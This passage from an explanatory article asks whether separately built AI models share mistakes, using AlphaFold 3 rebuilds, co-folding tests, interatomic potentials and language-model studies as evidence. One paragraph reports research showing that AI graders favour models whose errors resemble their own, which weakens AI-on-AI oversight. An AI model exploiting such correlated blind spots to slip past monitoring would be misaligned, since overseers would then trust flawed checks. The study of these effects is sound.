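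*Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended the decision in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability*. She said the journal sometimes accepts restrictions on code, for reasons such as biosecurity, and that pseudocode can support reproducibility instead. But biosecurity does not seem to have been the main obstacle. GEN reports that John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, said the companies had consulted more than 50 experts and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the small added risk. DeepMind's head of AI science, Pushmeet Kohli, gave a commercial reason. He is quoted in Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* as saying that DeepMind had to balance scientists' access against its parent company's plans to develop drugs through Isomorphic Labs.

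After more than 500 people signed the letter, the companies promised to release the model for academic use within six months. In November 2024, *Addendum* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) announced the release of the code for running it. Academics can also ask for the weights, the numbers the model learned in training, but DeepMind decides who gets them and forbids commercial use. With the code and weights, academics can test AlphaFold 3's predictions on a large scale, but finding out whether the published method produces a model this accurate still requires training a new one.

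### The rebuilt models

Other teams had started rebuilding AlphaFold 3 before its code was released. The table draws on the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) training page *How have AlphaFold 3’s predictions been validated?* and on Understanding AI.

| Model | Builder | What it took from AlphaFold 3 | Training data | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelixFold3, 2024 | PaddleHelix, a team at Baidu | Ideas added to the team's earlier models | Protein Data Bank to 30 September 2021; its own models' predictions | Builds on older HelixFold software |
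| Chai-1, September 2024 | Chai Discovery, a company | Most of the design and training method | Protein Data Bank to 2021 | Also uses a language model trained on protein sequences; accepts hints from experiments |
| Boltz-1, November 2024 | A laboratory at MIT | The general design | Protein Data Bank | Lets users specify the pocket |
| Protenix | ByteDance | Nearly everything | Protein Data Bank to 30 September 2021; predictions by AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold | Corrects and clarifies the published description |
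| OpenFold3, preview in October 2025 | A group led from Columbia University and funded by drug companies | Aims to reproduce the whole model | Protein Data Bank; newly computed AlphaFold 2 predictions | Releases its training data and training code |

Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 tested the paper describing it as well as the model. The Protenix team had to correct typographical errors and resolve ambiguities in the paper's description of the method. Hickey's second drawing program similarly exposed gaps in its specification.

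These models also share training data that an earlier model produced. The Protein Data Bank is small by machine learning standards, so DeepMind added tens of millions of AlphaFold 2's most confident predictions to AlphaFold 3's training data. The OpenFold team had to recompute a similar collection, which project leader Mohammed AlQuraishi estimates took about $15 million worth of computing, most of it donated. If AlphaFold 2 is confidently wrong about some type of protein, AlphaFold 3, Protenix and OpenFold3 can all learn the mistake, even though three different teams wrote their code. HelixFold3's training data instead included predictions from its own team's models, but those models were also trained on the Protein Data Bank.

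### What rebuilding confirmed

Chai Discovery reports that Chai-1 placed 77 per cent of ligands correctly on the standard PoseBusters test, compared with 76 per cent for AlphaFold 3. On FoldBench, which leaves out proteins and complexes similar to the training data, AlphaFold 3 placed 64.9 per cent correctly and Boltz-1 came second, almost ten percentage points lower. These results confirm that the published method reaches roughly the claimed accuracy. The gap on FoldBench could be due to details missing from the paper, different training data or less computing power.

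These success rates do not establish whether a particular prediction is right. Chai-1 and AlphaFold 3 each failed on about a quarter of the PoseBusters ligands, but their published scores don't show how many of those failures they shared. Both would fail on about 5.5 per cent of the ligands if their failures were independent, and on 23 per cent if their failures overlapped as much as possible.

The test may also be too easy. In *Three Papers Demonstrating That Cofolding Still Has a Ways to Go*, Walters describes eight PoseBusters structures that are nearly identical to ones deposited before 2021. A model can get these right by imitating a structure in its training data, and a rebuilt model can imitate the same one. Walters also describes a study by Peter Škrinjar and colleagues in which the success of co-folding models fell almost linearly as the test cases became less similar to the training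 data.

### Pockets that should no longer hold a ligand

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, changed proteins so that their ligands should no longer fit. They tested the co-folding models AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, the last of which is not a rebuilt AlphaFold 3. Their main example was CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, which carries energy in cells. They made three versions of CDK2, each with different replacements for the 11 amino acids that touch ATP, then used physical simulations to estimate how likely ATP was to stay bound.

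| Replacement for the 11 amino acids | Chance that ATP stays bound, by simulation | Where the models put ATP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | All four put it in or close to the right position |
| Glycine, the smallest amino acid | 42% | All four kept it in roughly the same position |
| Phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket | 0% | RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 left it in the pocket; the other models still favoured the pocket |
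| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | All four left it in the pocket |

The glycine result is weaker evidence of an error than it looks, because ATP often stayed bound in the simulation. In the other two cases ATP should have detached, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

All four models had been trained on CDK2 with ATP, so they might have memorized it. Masters and colleagues therefore repeated the test on MEK1 with an inhibitor, a complex that none of the models had been trained on. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 kept the inhibitor close to its original position after all three changes. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had misplaced the inhibitor even in the normal protein.

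Masters and colleagues suggest that the models' errors have a shared cause. Changing a few amino acids hardly affects the search for related proteins and similar known structures, so the models receive almost the same supporting information as before. Any model that relies heavily on this information will tend to predict the original complex, even if its code was written separately.

Nobody has made most of these altered proteins in a laboratory, so the expected answers come from simulation and chemical reasoning. It is also partly unfair to ask a co-folding model where a ligand binds when it doesn't bind, since the model has to put it somewhere, though it could still report low confidence. Masters and colleagues altered the pockets of 285 complexes in a standard collection and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Among predictions with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, between 42 and 52 per cent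 still had the ligand in its original position, compared with 78 per cent for the normal proteins. They ran only AlphaFold 3 on this larger set, so the results can't be used to count failures that the models shared.

The models did disagree when Masters and colleagues changed the ligand instead of the protein, adding methyl groups (small clusters of carbon and hydrogen) to a glucose molecule one at a time. In simulations, the sugar stayed bound 81 per cent of the time with one methyl group, 6 per cent with two and never with three or more. Chai-1 moved it out of the pocket after the first addition, which was probably too early. Boltz-1 still placed it near its original position after the last. A scientist who compared the two would have known that at least one was wrong.

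### Ligands that bind away from the main pocket

Many proteins have a main pocket and an allosteric site elsewhere, where a ligand can alter how the protein works. Eva Nittinger and colleagues at AstraZeneca chose 16 proteins whose structures had been measured both with a ligand in the main pocket and with one in the allosteric site. They ran three models on these proteins, Boltz-1, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and NeuralPLexer. Walters recounts that the models often put the allosteric ligand in the main pocket. When he repeated the test with Boltz-1, it placed most main-pocket ligands correctly but put most allosteric ligands more than 10 ångströms from their real positions.

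The measured complexes were all in the Protein Data Bank before 2021, so the models' training data probably included them. However, Nittinger and colleagues point out that most of the archive's structures of these proteins have a ligand in the main pocket, and Walters suggests that these may outweigh the few with an allosteric ligand. When Nittinger's team gave the models two copies of the ligand, so that one could fill the main pocket, the models placed about half of the allosteric ligands near the right site.

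Walters reports "notable agreement" between the three models, though he doesn't say how often they failed on the same ligand. Only Boltz-1 follows AlphaFold 3's design, so a fault in that design cannot explain the whole pattern. The contents of the archive are a more likely cause, and they affect the other rebuilt models too.

### Hundreds of new ligands on one protein

The best evidence on shared errors comes from *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, 2026), a study of Mac1, part of a protein in the virus that causes COVID-19. Brian Shoichet and James Fraser, who co-wrote the protest letter, helped lead the study. The team had determined the structures of 551 ligands bound to Mac1 but had not published them, so no model could have trained on them. They used the 489 clearest structures to test three co-folding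 models and DOCK3.7, an older kind of program that fits a ligand into a measured protein structure using approximate physics.

| Method | Ligands placed correctly | Correlation of its errors with AlphaFold 3's |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 3 | About 70% | – |
| Chai-1 | About 70% | 0.72 |
| Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1 | 53% | 0.52 |
| DOCK3.7 | 40% | 0.45 |

Each error is the distance between a ligand's predicted and measured positions. A correlation between the two methods' errors shows that the same ligands tended to be difficult for both, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model of software failures. It doesn't show that both methods put the ligand in the same wrong place.

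The correlation between their distances gives a rough idea of how often AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 failed together. If each fails on 30 per cent of the ligands, both will fail on 9 per cent if their failures are independent, and on about 24 per cent if their failures are as strongly correlated as their distances. In the second case, Chai-1 will be wrong on about four-fifths of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 gets wrong. The 24 per cent figure is only an estimate, because the two correlations may differ.

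Kim and colleagues also compared the predicted positions directly. For most of AlphaFold 3's large errors, the other method was also far from the truth. In some cases, it had put the ligand in a similar wrong position, so the agreement would have misled a scientist who had no measurement. In others, the two predictions were far apart, and comparing them would have revealed a problem.

DOCK3.7's errors were the least correlated with AlphaFold 3's, which suggests that a method based on physics could be a better check than a rebuilt model. But DOCK3.7 placed only 40 per cent of the ligands correctly, while AlphaFold 3 placed about 70 per cent, so DOCK3.7 must have been wrong about at least 30 per cent of the ligands while AlphaFold 3 was right. A scientist who rejected every AlphaFold 3 prediction that differed from DOCK3.7's would have discarded many correct ones.

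The models' confidence scores were only moderately useful. Given one correct and one incorrect prediction, AlphaFold 3's score was higher for the correct one about 76 per cent of the time, and Chai-1's about 75 per cent. All the methods misplaced the flexible ligand AVI-4225, although AlphaFold 3's confidence was 86 out of 100 and Chai-1's was 0.91 out of 1. The crystal may partly explain this error, because one end of the ligand presses against a neighbouring protein that would not be there in solution.

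Unlike Škrinjar and colleagues, Kim and colleagues found no meaningful link between AlphaFold 3's errors and how much a ligand resembled those in its training data. The two findings are compatible because all the Mac1 ligands bind to the same part of one protein, and up to 326 structures of that protein with other ligands were public before the models' training data ended. The models were predicting how new ligands bind in a familiar pocket, so the Mac1 results are little guide to how often the models would fail together on an unfamiliar protein.

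The ranking reversed on a different task. Kim and colleagues took more than 2,300 molecules that DOCK3.7 had selected for three other proteins and that chemists had then tested. They compared how well each program's score separated the molecules that bound from those that did not. DOCK3.7's score ranked a true ligand above a false one 71 to 79 per cent of the time. AlphaFold 3's confidence score did so 46 to 61 per cent of the time, while random guessing would score 50 per cent. The comparison may be unfair to AlphaFold 3, since DOCK3.7 had chosen the molecules.

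### Antibodies and other protein complexes

An antibody is a protein that the immune system makes to attach to a target, such as part of a virus. Antibodies and their targets have not evolved together as the parts of an ordinary protein have, so related sequences give the models little help. *AI-driven drug reposition for pathogens* reports that AlphaFold 3 did better than its rivals on FoldBench but predicted only 47.9 per cent of antibody-target complexes acceptably and 13.4 per cent to a high standard.

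*Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* found that a model's chance of making at least one correct prediction for a complex rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of runs, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. However, AlphaFold 2, AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 all had trouble identifying which of their predictions was correct. They share this kind of weakness, but success rates alone cannot show whether they fail on the same complexes. AlphaFold 3 was the most accurate of the four, but its performance fell considerably when its training data contained nothing similar.

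There is some evidence that AlphaFold 3's results for protein complexes in general overlap with those of AlphaFold 2. *Assessing scoring metrics for AlphaFold2 and AlphaFold3 protein complex predictions* compared AlphaFold 3 with two ways of running AlphaFold 2. The three sets of predictions were of comparable quality in 78.4 per cent of cases, and AlphaFold 3 alone was correct in 12.9 per cent. For high-quality predictions, all three matched in only 57.1 per cent of cases. Much of this overlap may occur because some complexes are easy to predict, rather than because the models share a method.

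### Proteins with more than one shape

Some proteins change shape as they work, so a model that predicts only one shape can mislead even when that shape is correct. Twenty of the Mac1 ligands made a loop of the protein swing open by about 8 ångströms, and AlphaFold 3 predicted none of these openings. Another 19 twisted part of the protein's backbone. AlphaFold 3 predicted four of these twists correctly, but also predicted eight that did not occur. It still placed many of these ligands correctly.

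The most extreme cases are fold-switching proteins, which rebuild part of their structure, for example from a spiral into a flat sheet. Lee and Porter (2026), in *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, estimate that they make up perhaps 4 to 5 per cent of all proteins. In a test they describe, researchers used several versions of AlphaFold, including AlphaFold 3, to generate about 300,000 structures for 92 fold-switching proteins. The models found the less common shape for only 35 per cent of these proteins, even though both shapes of each had been in the training data. For proteins whose second shape was not in the training data, the models found it in one case out of seven. Other co-folding models do not predict these shapes reliably either.

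Patrick Bryant and Frank Noé helped to explain these failures by retraining AlphaFold 2 without the alternative shapes. The resulting model, CFold, found 57 per cent of alternative shapes, mostly where the change was small or moderate, but it consistently failed on fold-switching proteins. This suggests that AlphaFold 2's successes on those proteins depended on having the second shape in its training data.

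Hannah Wayment-Steele and colleagues had argued instead that AlphaFold 2 can infer the second shape from carefully chosen groups of related sequences. Lee and Porter gave CFold 12 of these groups and generated 1,200 structures, none of which matched experiment. Lee and Porter are on one side of this dispute, and CFold's failure could also mean that retraining made it worse at inferring shapes from related sequences. Still, changing the training data while keeping the design tests memorization more directly than comparing two models trained on the same archive.

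### The models in 2026

Understanding AI reports that scientists who need an open model often use Boltz-2, released in June 2025, which also estimates how strongly a ligand binds. Its training data included later structures than AlphaFold 3's, as well as molecular simulations. On Mac1, its errors resembled AlphaFold 3's less than Chai-1's did, but it also placed fewer ligands correctly.

Boltz-2 seems to have learned some physics as well as particular structures. In *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, Hasyim (2026) developed a way to sample the rare shapes the model can produce and compared them with experiments. The model reproduced physically reasonable changes of shape but favoured shapes close to the crystal structures it was trained on.

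The next models may be trained on data that was not used for the existing ones. Drug companies hold hundreds of thousands of unpublished protein structures, and a company called Apheris is preparing to train a version of OpenFold3 on some of them. This version will start from OpenFold3, so it may keep some of the shared errors. Only the companies that contribute data will be able to use it, so outsiders will again be unable to check its predictions.

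## Do models with different designs and training data make different mistakes?

The models rebuilt from AlphaFold 3 share both a design and an archive of training data, so it is hard to tell which causes their common errors. Models that predict the forces between atoms are more informative, because research groups have trained different designs on the same data and the same design on different data. Researchers have also compared language models from rival companies on thousands of questions with known answers.

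### Three potentials with the same bias

An interatomic potential predicts the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the force on each atom. Chemists can calculate both with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, but this is too slow for simulations of many thousands of atoms. A potential trained on DFT calculations can approximate their results much faster.

The energy is like the height of a landscape. Atoms at rest lie at the bottom of a valley, and anywhere else, a steeper slope means a stronger force on them. An ion moving through a crystal has to cross a ridge between two valleys, and the height of the ridge is called the barrier.

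Deng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning*, tested M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, three potentials from 2022 and 2023 designed for almost any material. Deng's group had built CHGNet. The designs differ considerably, and MACE-MP-0 has about 21 times as many adjustable parameters as M3GNet. The tests compared the potentials' predictions with DFT calculations on tasks that their training data hardly covered.

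| Test | Number of cases | Result compared with DFT |
|---|---|---|
| Energy needed to create a surface | 147 surfaces | Too low, with a few exceptions for MACE-MP-0 and M3GNet |
| Energy of a missing, extra or misplaced atom | About 130 defects | Mostly too low |
| Highest frequency at which the atoms vibrate | 229 compounds | Too low in more than 90% |
| Barrier to a moving magnesium ion | 470 paths | Mostly too low; average errors of 0.30 eV (MACE-MP-0), 0.39 eV (CHGNet) and 0.49 eV (M3GNet) |
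| Forces in hot, distorted crystals | 1,000 compounds | Too weak in more than 90% |

All three potentials predicted lower ridges and gentler slopes than DFT did, which Deng and colleagues call softening. Random errors would have fallen about equally on both sides of the DFT values. The rate at which ions cross a ridge depends exponentially on its height, so at room temperature, a ridge that is 0.3 eV too low makes the predicted rate about 100,000 times too high. A chemist looking for a battery material might find that all three potentials predicted fast-moving ions and wrongly take their agreement as confirmation.

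All three potentials were trained on data from the Materials Project, a public database. It contains DFT calculations in which atoms start near a plausible position and settle into the nearest energy minimum. Most of the recorded steps are therefore close to a minimum, where forces are small, and the data include few surfaces, defects or energy ridges between minima. CHGNet and MACE-MP-0 were trained on the same 1.58 million structures, and M3GNet on about 188,000.

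GNoME, a potential from Google DeepMind, gives further evidence that the data caused the softening. It was markedly too soft when its builders trained it on M3GNet's data, and still too soft, but less so, when they trained it on 89 million structures. The larger dataset was also more varied, so this comparison doesn't show whether size or variety helped. Design has some influence too, since MACE-MP-0, the largest of the three potentials, was the least soft.

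Because the bias is regular, it is easy to reduce once it is found. Deng and colleagues plotted CHGNet's forces for one lithium compound against the DFT forces and found a slope of 0.859, so the predicted forces were about 14 per cent too weak. They then multiplied all of CHGNet's energies by a single number, chosen using one DFT calculation of a distorted arrangement of atoms. The slope rose to 0.965, and the average error in the forces fell from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström.

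Across the 1,000 compounds, though, such rescaling would typically remove only about 15 per cent of the error. The remaining error is not uniform softening, and the study does not report whether it occurred on the same structures for all three potentials. The potentials clearly share a bias, but the overall correlation between their errors is unknown.

All these tests also use DFT results as the correct answers. If DFT is wrong about a material, potentials trained on it will tend to be wrong in the same way, and only a laboratory measurement or a better calculation could reveal the error.

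### Passing a bias on through the choice of examples

AlphaFold 2's mistakes can enter later models directly, because those models train on its predictions. Wong and Yang (2026) found in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* that a potential can also influence a later one even when all the training answers come from DFT. They wanted to adapt MACE-MP-0b, a version of MACE-MP-0, to a liquid made from choline chloride and citric acid, with cobalt and lithium ions dissolved in it. MACE-MP-0b's training data consisted of solid crystals and contained neither choline chloride nor citric acid.

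They simulated the liquid with the original potential, recalculated up to 50 snapshots with DFT, and trained the potential further on the results. They also tried this in stages, retraining after each stretch of simulation so that an improved potential generated the next snapshots. Both procedures used the same simulated time and number of snapshots.

On 22 test arrangements, the original potential's energies were typically wrong by 21.2 meV per atom. Retraining once on 50 snapshots reduced this to 10.2, and retraining in stages reduced it to 5.8. Simulations with the potentials retrained only once also produced chemical reactions that should not have happened. Every snapshot had correct DFT values, but the simulations run with the biased potential had covered too narrow a range of arrangements.

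This evidence comes from one liquid, and the forces, unlike the energies, were about equally accurate with either procedure. Retraining once also used five separate starting arrangements, while retraining in stages used only one. Using five would normally give better results, so this difference is unlikely to explain why retraining once gave less accurate energies.

### Do better models become more alike inside?

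Researchers usually compare scientific models by their internal workings instead of their errors. A model turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates its prediction from that list. Researchers can't compare two models' lists number by number, because even the lengths may differ. But they can check whether inputs with similar lists in one model also have similar lists in the other.

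Suppose two models each process 1,000 materials, and a researcher finds every material's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If the two lists for a material share four neighbours on average, the overlap is 40 per cent. Two unrelated models would have an overlap of about 1 per cent.

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues compared 59 models this way in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (December 2025). Some models take the positions of atoms as input, some take molecules written as strings of letters, and others take proteins. The main measure was related to neighbour overlap, and another compared all the distances between inputs, near and far. The two usually gave similar results.

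Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately also had representations closer to those of the most accurate model, UMA Medium. Even models that take strings of letters as input had representations similar to those of some models that use atomic positions. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models are converging on a common representation of physical reality.

Shared training data could explain part of this. The test materials came from the OMat24 dataset, and most of the models that use atomic positions had trained on it. When Edamadaka and colleagues arranged the models in a family tree by similarity, a MACE model trained on small organic molecules was far from nearly all the other potentials, including a MACE model with a very similar design that had been trained on materials. They conclude that training data influence a model's representations more than its design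 does, which fits the softening results.

When Edamadaka and colleagues tested models trained mainly on solid materials with unfamiliar molecules from the OMol25 collection, the models' errors in energy increased. Their representations matched less closely on which molecules were near neighbours, although the overall arrangements of the molecules became more similar. Nearly all the representations had collapsed into a form that contained little information, so this overall similarity is no reason to trust the models.

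### Critics of convergence

Researchers disagree about how to measure convergence even in image and language models, where the idea became popular. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capable models of every kind approach a shared representation of reality, partly because the overlap between image and language models' nearest neighbours grew as the models improved. In 2026 Koepke and colleagues found that this overlap fell sharply when they enlarged the test set but counted the same number of neighbours. They concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

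Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that at least part of this collapse comes from how it is measured. Among 1,000 photographs, the ten nearest neighbours of a picture of a dog may just be other dogs, but among 100,000 they may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, so the larger set is a much finer test. When they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the test set, the overlap stayed nearly stable in many of their comparisons.

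Gröger and colleagues raised another criticism, correcting the scores by comparing them with those from randomly paired inputs. After this correction, larger models still shared more close neighbours than smaller ones did, but their overall arrangements were hardly more alike. Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend. Gröger's group had compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept only the highest score, and high scores arise by chance more easily in some models than in others. Shi and colleagues therefore regard overall convergence as an open question.

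None of these three groups studied models of molecules or materials. Edamadaka and colleagues do report that their main measure stayed stable when they made it depend on closer neighbours, so their result is less likely to depend on one choice of scale.

### Similar representations do not prove shared errors

Two accurate models should have similar representations, just as two good thermometers rise and fall together. The similarity doesn't show whether the models also make the same mistakes.

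Models with identical representations can make different errors, because the prediction also depends on the final calculation. Deng and colleagues corrected CHGNet by adding one multiplication at the end and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The original and corrected versions therefore have the same representations, but for the lithium compound the original gives forces 14 per cent too weak, while the corrected version gives forces only 3.5 per cent too weak. Two models with very different representations can also share an error if it was in the answers they learned from.

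To measure shared errors, researchers have to compare the models' answers with the truth, one input at a time. The study of ligands on the Mac1 protein did this for co-folding models. Much larger comparisons exist for language models, which scientists now use to answer questions about their fields. These comparisons are only indirect evidence about scientific predictors, because answering exam questions is different from predicting an experiment.

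### The same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, collected models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and Hugging Face's had 349 models and 12,032 questions. All the models date from early 2025 or before. For each pair of models, the researchers took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

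| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer, on average | If models chose among wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but on Helm, accuracy had a larger effect. According to the researchers' statistical fit, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. For two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the figure would be about 74 per cent. Coming from the same company added only about two percentage points.

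Some of this agreement would occur even if the models were independent. Question writers try to make the wrong answers on multiple-choice tests tempting, so people who had never met would often choose the same one. A mistake in the answer key would also make two correct models appear to share an error, and such mistakes would account for a growing share of the models' apparent errors as the models improved.

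Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that errors become more alike as models improve. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for this. They started from one called error consistency:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

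Here "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81 per cent of the questions and both wrong on 1 per cent, so we would expect them to agree on 82 per cent. If they actually agree on 91 per cent, the error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to treat two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to account for the probability each model gives to each answer.

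Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Hard questions alone can make models fail together, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for computer programs. But Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty is unlikely to explain the trend. Their models came from the same Hugging Face leaderboard that Kim and colleagues used, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

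Models are also poor at marking the work of other models that make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark written answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024, marked 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, as correct, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had got 51 per cent right and the smaller Qwen model 41 per cent. All nine models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

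### Three forecasters and an effective number of 1.2

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (the last two from 2024) on 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The questions came from the forecasting website Metaculus. Spiro defined a model's error as its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlations between pairs of models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74, an average of 0.77.

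The formula for correlated measurements gives an effective number of

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2.

On this calculation, consulting all three models is worth little more than consulting one, and Spiro describes them as "a single oracle with noise".

That conclusion is too strong, because the outcome is part of every error. Suppose that half the questions turn out "yes", and that two people pick their forecasts at random, without reading the questions or consulting each other. Their forecasts average 50 per cent, with a typical spread of 20 percentage points. Whenever the outcome is "yes", both forecasts are usually too low, and whenever it is "no", both are usually too high. The outcome has a variance of 0.5², or 0.25, and each person's forecasts have a variance of 0.2², or 0.04. The correlation between their errors is therefore

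0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86.

These two people have nothing in common, yet their errors are more strongly correlated than those of the language models. Errors are independent if they are unrelated among questions with the same answer, so a fair test would calculate the correlation separately for questions that turned out "yes" and those that turned out "no". The true effective number is therefore probably higher than 1.2, but the published correlations don't show by how much.

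The average errors are better evidence of a shared bias. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude Sonnet and 14 for Gemini. Spiro suggests the models learned human biases from their training data. Human forecasters' errors before ChatGPT's release varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors, but that comparison covers only five topics.

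### When agreement picked out the right answer

Agreement between models can still be useful. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) tested a panel of four models from 2025 and early 2026: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Each model solved every problem once, without seeing the others' work.

In one experiment, Qwen3-235B produced 12 solutions to each problem, and the task was to pick a correct one. Choosing the model's most common answer was right on 11 of 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Choosing the answer favoured by the panel was right on 17, the only problems for which any of the 12 solutions was correct. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the panel's advantage was only 2.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

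The answers on which all four models agreed show the difference between subjects more clearly:

| Test | Correct when all four agreed | All four gave the same wrong answer, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 and 2025 | 100% | 0% |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 99.5% | 0.4% |
| GPQA, graduate science | 76.9% | 3.0% |
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 70.2% | 14.3% |

The GPQA figures imply that all four models agreed on only 26 of the 198 questions and were wrong on six of them. The models made the same six errors because they applied the same convention or rule of thumb where it led to the wrong answer. In one kind of error, every model gave a thermochemical quantity in the usual textbook unit. In another, every model linked an absorption line, a dark line in the spectrum of starlight, to its most common astronomical source.

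The panel's most common answer was right on only 37 per cent of the GPQA questions, where guessing would score 25 per cent. Models of this generation usually do much better, so the way Liu ran them may have lowered their scores. Their rate of shared errors could differ in normal use.

Liu also measured the correlation between the models' errors, counting each answer only as right or wrong. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated answers from one model, 0.52 between models of the same family and 0.47 between models from different families, so separate development reduced the correlation, but much of it remained.

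Agreement worked well in mathematics despite this correlation because a wrong answer can be almost any number. Even when several models fail on the same problem, they usually give different answers. In Liu's simplest formula, s is the chance that a model which is wrong gives the most popular wrong answer. For M models,

chance that all agree on a wrong answer = chance that all are wrong × sᴹ.

If four models are each wrong 40 per cent of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.47, the full formula gives about an 18 per cent chance that all four are wrong. They agree on a wrong answer 0.14 per cent of the time if s is 0.3, and 7.3 per cent of the time if s is 0.8.

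Repeated answers from one model are much weaker evidence, because the model may keep making the same mistake. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) analysed data in which GPT-4.1, released in 2025, answered each question 50 times. In four sets of GPQA data, the most common answer was wrong in 42 to 60 per cent of cases. The model often repeated one particular wrong answer to a question, and this tendency alone accounted for 81 to 93 per cent of the agreement among its answers when the majority was wrong.

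### When disagreement flagged a wrong answer

A second model can also help detect errors without solving the problem itself. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had one model answer a question, then used the probability a second model gave each word of the answer to calculate the answer's perplexity. The perplexity is 2 if the second model gives every word a probability of one half, and 100 if it gives every word a probability of one in a hundred. A high perplexity suggests that the answer may be wrong.

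They tested seven small models released up to 2025, from five families including Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo-3. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, a wrong answer had a higher perplexity than a right one 73 per cent of the time on average. The first model's own uncertainty picked out the wrong answer only 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

The second model was most useful when the first was confidently wrong. OLMo-3's uncertainty about its own MMLU answers was almost useless as a warning of errors, scoring 50 per cent, while perplexity under Qwen2.5 scored 90 per cent. Both models have about seven billion adjustable numbers, though Qwen2.5 was more accurate. Across all the pairs tested on MMLU, however, the gap in accuracy between the two models had no clear effect on how well the method worked. Gorbett and Jana suggest that other differences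 between the models matter more.

The method worked less well on other tasks. On school mathematics problems, perplexity typically identified the wrong answer about 65 to 70 per cent of the time. On trivia questions, a model's uncertainty about its own answer was sometimes the better warning. For example, when Llama 3 answered with a supporting text, its own uncertainty identified the wrong answer 89 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for perplexity measured by Qwen2.5. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that having the second model produce its own answer gives a better warning, but this takes much more computation.

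### Why the results differ

The studies that found shared errors don't contradict those that found agreement useful. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, whereas Liu looked at questions on which the models agreed, most of which may have been easy.

Suppose two models each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly. Both are right on 85 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 5 per cent. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time, which is 3 per cent of all questions. They therefore agree on 88 per cent of questions, and the answer they agree on is right about 97 per cent of the time (85 out of 88). The table compares this pair with two weaker models that each answer 40 per cent of questions correctly. Both weaker models are right on 25 per cent of the questions and both are wrong on 45 per cent.

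| Accuracy of each model | Agreed answers that are right, if 60% of shared errors match | Agreed answers that are right, if 10% match |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 40% | 48% | 85% |

Agreement is therefore most misleading when the models are often wrong and their wrong answers tend to match. Multiple-choice questions make matching more likely because they offer only a few wrong answers. This helps explain why Liu's panel did worse on MMLU-Pro than on mathematics, although its models were also less accurate on MMLU-Pro. A shared convention also makes wrong answers more likely to match, as it did on GPQA.

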